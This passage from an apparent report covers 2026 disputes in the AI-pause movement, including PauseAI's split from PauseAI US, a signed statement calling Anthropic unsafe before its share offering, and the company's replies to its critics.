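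According to the email, PauseAI endorsed "pointing out harmful actions" but condemned attacks on people's character. The email's reasons were that such attacks conflicted with the group's commitment to nonviolence, both in principle and in their results, and that a broad movement could not run on "personal drama and shaming." Elmore took nearly the opposite position. She had written, "It's wrong to work for the AI companies and it's wrong to defend them," and added that there was no right way to deliver this criticism because people did not want to hear it.

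Many readers who disliked Elmore's approach also disliked PauseAI's rule. They pointed out that people judge character largely by actions, and that it is hard to decide whether to trust a company's promises without asking whether its leaders keep their word. Some critics thought the real problem was inaccurate accusations. They argued that if PauseAI US had exaggerated the dangers of existing AI systems, people would have asked it to be accurate, and nobody would have called the exaggeration a breach of nonviolence.

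Defenders of the rule distinguished between what individuals and organizations should say. PauseAI can verify that OpenAI's board tried to fire Altman and that he remained chief executive, or that Anthropic weakened an earlier commitment. But it can't know what all its members think of either company's leaders, they argued, and once an organization judges someone's motives, many supporters will repeat that judgment. Others said the rule was about which criticism works, not which is true. Someone told that an action was harmful can stop doing it, but someone whose character is attacked has less reason to listen.

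The argument also covered punishment. Elmore had cited the Nuremberg trials as a precedent for holding AI developers responsible after a disaster. One objection was that researchers inside the companies would have less reason to supply evidence for a pause if they expected the winners to prosecute them. Another was that people fight harder when they have no safe way to back down. Elmore's defenders replied that trials are society's alternative to violence, and that most people would expect the state to prosecute anyone who built a doomsday machine.

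Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wrote that in PauseAI's position he would be "frantic to sever ties," but he did not endorse every reason the group gave. Other readers thought the dispute sounded like petty infighting.

Since the two groups' demands were nearly the same, the dispute was mainly about conduct, and the shared name meant that one group's conduct hurt the other. One British supporter had hesitated to join PauseAI's UK branch because outsiders could easily assume that it approved of Elmore's approach. A quarrel between close allies can therefore become worse than one between groups with different programs, such as PauseAI and Encode, because nobody blames PauseAI for what Encode says.

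Money probably made the problem more urgent. PauseAI was running out of funds, and several commenters believed that large donors were avoiding it because of PauseAI US. Some suspected that PauseAI had written its rule on character to reassure those donors. The timing fits that suspicion, but losing volunteers alone would also have given PauseAI reason to act. Outsiders cannot tell whether its leaders made the break because donors wanted it or because they believed in it themselves.

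The email did not settle who could use the name. One commenter suggested that a funder broker a deal in which PauseAI US would give up the name and Elmore would start a more confrontational organization under a new one. PauseAI could also rename itself without anyone's permission, but it would lose the recognition it had built since 2023, and the group it had just disowned would keep the name.

### The November statement against Anthropic

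On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, *The MisAnthropic Statement* accused the company of racing to build self-improving AI despite its own warnings that such systems could escape human control. It concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and said the company was trying to amass power "in the name of the greater good."

*Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the statement's organizers accused Anthropic of presenting self-improving AI to investors as an advantage, of abandoning in February its commitments to pause on its own if necessary, and of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

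The signatories included AI safety researchers, critics of the AI safety movement, and accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. "People in this coalition disagree on almost everything," said Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. Fournes and Elmore both signed, less than three months after their organizations split. So did Soares, the head of ControlAI, and two leaders of the Future of Life Institute. Signing a short text takes little effort and requires no further cooperation, so the two PauseAI groups could agree on it without repairing their relationship. On a narrow reading, Fournes could sign without breaking his own rule, because the statement criticizes a company and names no individual.

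On the day of publication, the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) said that the Center had "joined a rare coalition" by signing. Six days later, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, told the Center's newsletter readers that it had led the effort. Both descriptions are accurate. Saying that the Center had joined made the coalition look broader to the press, and saying that it had led gave it credit with its followers.

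Anthropic gave its most detailed answer to such charges a month before the statement. In October, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer who had worked on California's AI bills for Encode, published nine criticisms, and Amodei replied to them. The table groups the main criticisms, following Mowshowitz's summary.

| Calvin's criticism | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| Anthropic made deals for $500 billion in computing power, is designing its own chips and uses AI heavily to speed up AI research | This is ordinary business that began before his call for the industry to slow its pace |
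| It dropped its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop, and adopted a weaker framework with no binding rules on internal use of its models | The company needed flexibility |
| It played down hacking incidents in a letter to Congress and circulated a draft bill that would override parts of state law | It could have handled these better |

Amodei also listed decisions that he said had lost Anthropic money or political favor, including its support for California's law and export controls and its strict safeguards against biological weapons. Mowshowitz agrees that they did, but thinks that in several cases other considerations forced the company to make them.

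The draft bill mattered particularly to governance-focused groups, because a federal law that overrides state laws could undo some of their achievements. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal lobbying, who said the company had shared the draft with a few congressional offices that wanted to see its ideas as legislation. Cimino added that the text left out some provisions the company wanted. Mowshowitz replied that a group that circulates a bill is telling Congress what it is willing to accept. Calvin's criticism shows that working with Anthropic on one law does not prevent someone from opposing it on another.

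In September, after another public attack, a spokesperson told City AM that Anthropic had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry." The company cited its scaling policy, which it said sets out when to slow development. Critics objected that the February version of that policy no longer committed Anthropic to stop unilaterally. Both sides could be right, since a policy can describe when a company should slow down without requiring it to do so alone.

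The organizers seem to have acted more out of conviction than for money. The Center for AI Safety could have lost funding, since the fund that had backed its lobbying arm depends on Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic. The organizers clearly chose the timing to attract attention, but a group that believed the charges would also have wanted people to hear them before buying shares.

Money may better explain why some groups stayed silent. Hendrycks has said that some agreed privately but feared for their relationships or funding. He had a reason to make support seem wider than the signatures suggested, and outsiders can't check a claim about unnamed groups. Nobody on the early list of signatories gave Encode or the Secure AI Project as an affiliation. That fits his account, but their staff may instead have disagreed with the wording, signed later or not been invited.

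### Effects on donors, officials and the public

Nobody has published research measuring how any of these disputes affected donations, officials' decisions or public opinion. The evidence about donors and volunteers consists of individual remarks, such as those of the $30,000 donor and the hesitant British supporter, and people who comment on a quarrel are unlikely to be typical of those who might give or join.

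The statement had more than 1,000 signatures by November 24, which is evidence of support but not of influence. Anthropic's share offering raised a record sum of more than $81 billion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks. The statement evidently did not prevent a successful sale, but nobody can know whether the offering would have raised more without it.

The effect of the PauseAI break would be especially hard to isolate. On September 9, within days of the argument over Fournes's email, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned because he feared that AI could cause human extinction. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, report that public attention to AI risk then surged, and that company heads drew more attention to it by calling for a slowdown. A rise in PauseAI's membership that month could have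 come from Coxon's announcement alone.

Both sides can also cite Coxon's resignation. People listened to him partly because he had worked at Anthropic, which supports the argument for having safety-minded people inside the companies. But he drew that attention by leaving and saying why, as Elmore had urged such people to do.

In an Austrian experiment, a moderate climate group gained by distancing itself from radicals. This is only a rough guide to what PauseAI might gain from its break with PauseAI US, because the two groups differed over how to speak about people, and much of the public may not know they are separate. PauseAI could learn more from its own records by comparing how monthly sign-ups and first-time donations changed after September in the United States, where the confusion is probably greatest, and in other countries.
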